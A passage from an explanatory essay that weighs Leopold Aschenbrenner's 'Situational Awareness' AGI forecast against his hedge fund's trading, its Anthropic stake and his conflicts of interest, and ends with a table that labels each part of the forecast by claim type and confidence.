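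*SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness* (Parmar, Doherty and White, 2026) reported that the US Securities and Exchange Commission asked banks in August for information about the fund's trading. Such an inquiry doesn't imply wrongdoing. By the end of September the fund owned more than $440 million of shares in SharonAI, an Australian AI cloud company. These shares fell 58% in October, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff*, though outsiders can't tell whether Aschenbrenner still held them.

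His largest known financial interest is now in Anthropic. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* (2026) estimates the fund's stake at $5 billion and reports that he has discussed borrowing again. He also married Avital Balwit, chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive, according to Roytburg's article. These ties give readers reason to discount what he writes about Anthropic today more heavily than the 2024 essay.

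The 439% gain and the July losses are both poor evidence about whether AGI will arrive by 2027. Data-centre shares can rise sharply without AGI, and they can fall sharply while AI keeps improving if investors had expected more. Starting again after such a loss suggests Aschenbrenner believes his forecast, but outside investors bear most of the risk. In March 2026, the firm and people connected to it owned only about 4% of the fund.

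### A separate label for each part

The essay's count of computing power has held up well, but that doesn't make its case for racing China more credible. Dismissing the whole essay as promotion or accepting it all as science would therefore be a mistake. In the table, confidence means how likely the claim is to be right, judged in December 2026.

| Part of the forecast | Label | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
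| Training compute grows about threefold a year | Projection from measurements | High so far, moderate through 2027 |
| Algorithms improve about as fast | Projection from rough estimates | Moderate |
| Unhobbling turns chatbots into agents | Expert judgment, without a measured total | High, because it has largely happened |
| AI can do an AI researcher's work by the end of 2027 | Projection combined with an analogy | About even |
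| AI research speeds up tenfold by the end of 2028 | Scientific hypothesis, mostly untested | Low to moderate |
| The government takes over AGI research by the end of 2028 | Political forecast and advocacy | Low |
| Superintelligence gives one country a lasting, decisive lead | Disputed factual premise | Low to moderate |
| America must win the race | Value judgment, with some signs of ideology | No probability applies |
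| The fund gains if investors believe in the AI build-out | Possible motive for promotion | High that the interest exists, but it says nothing about dates |
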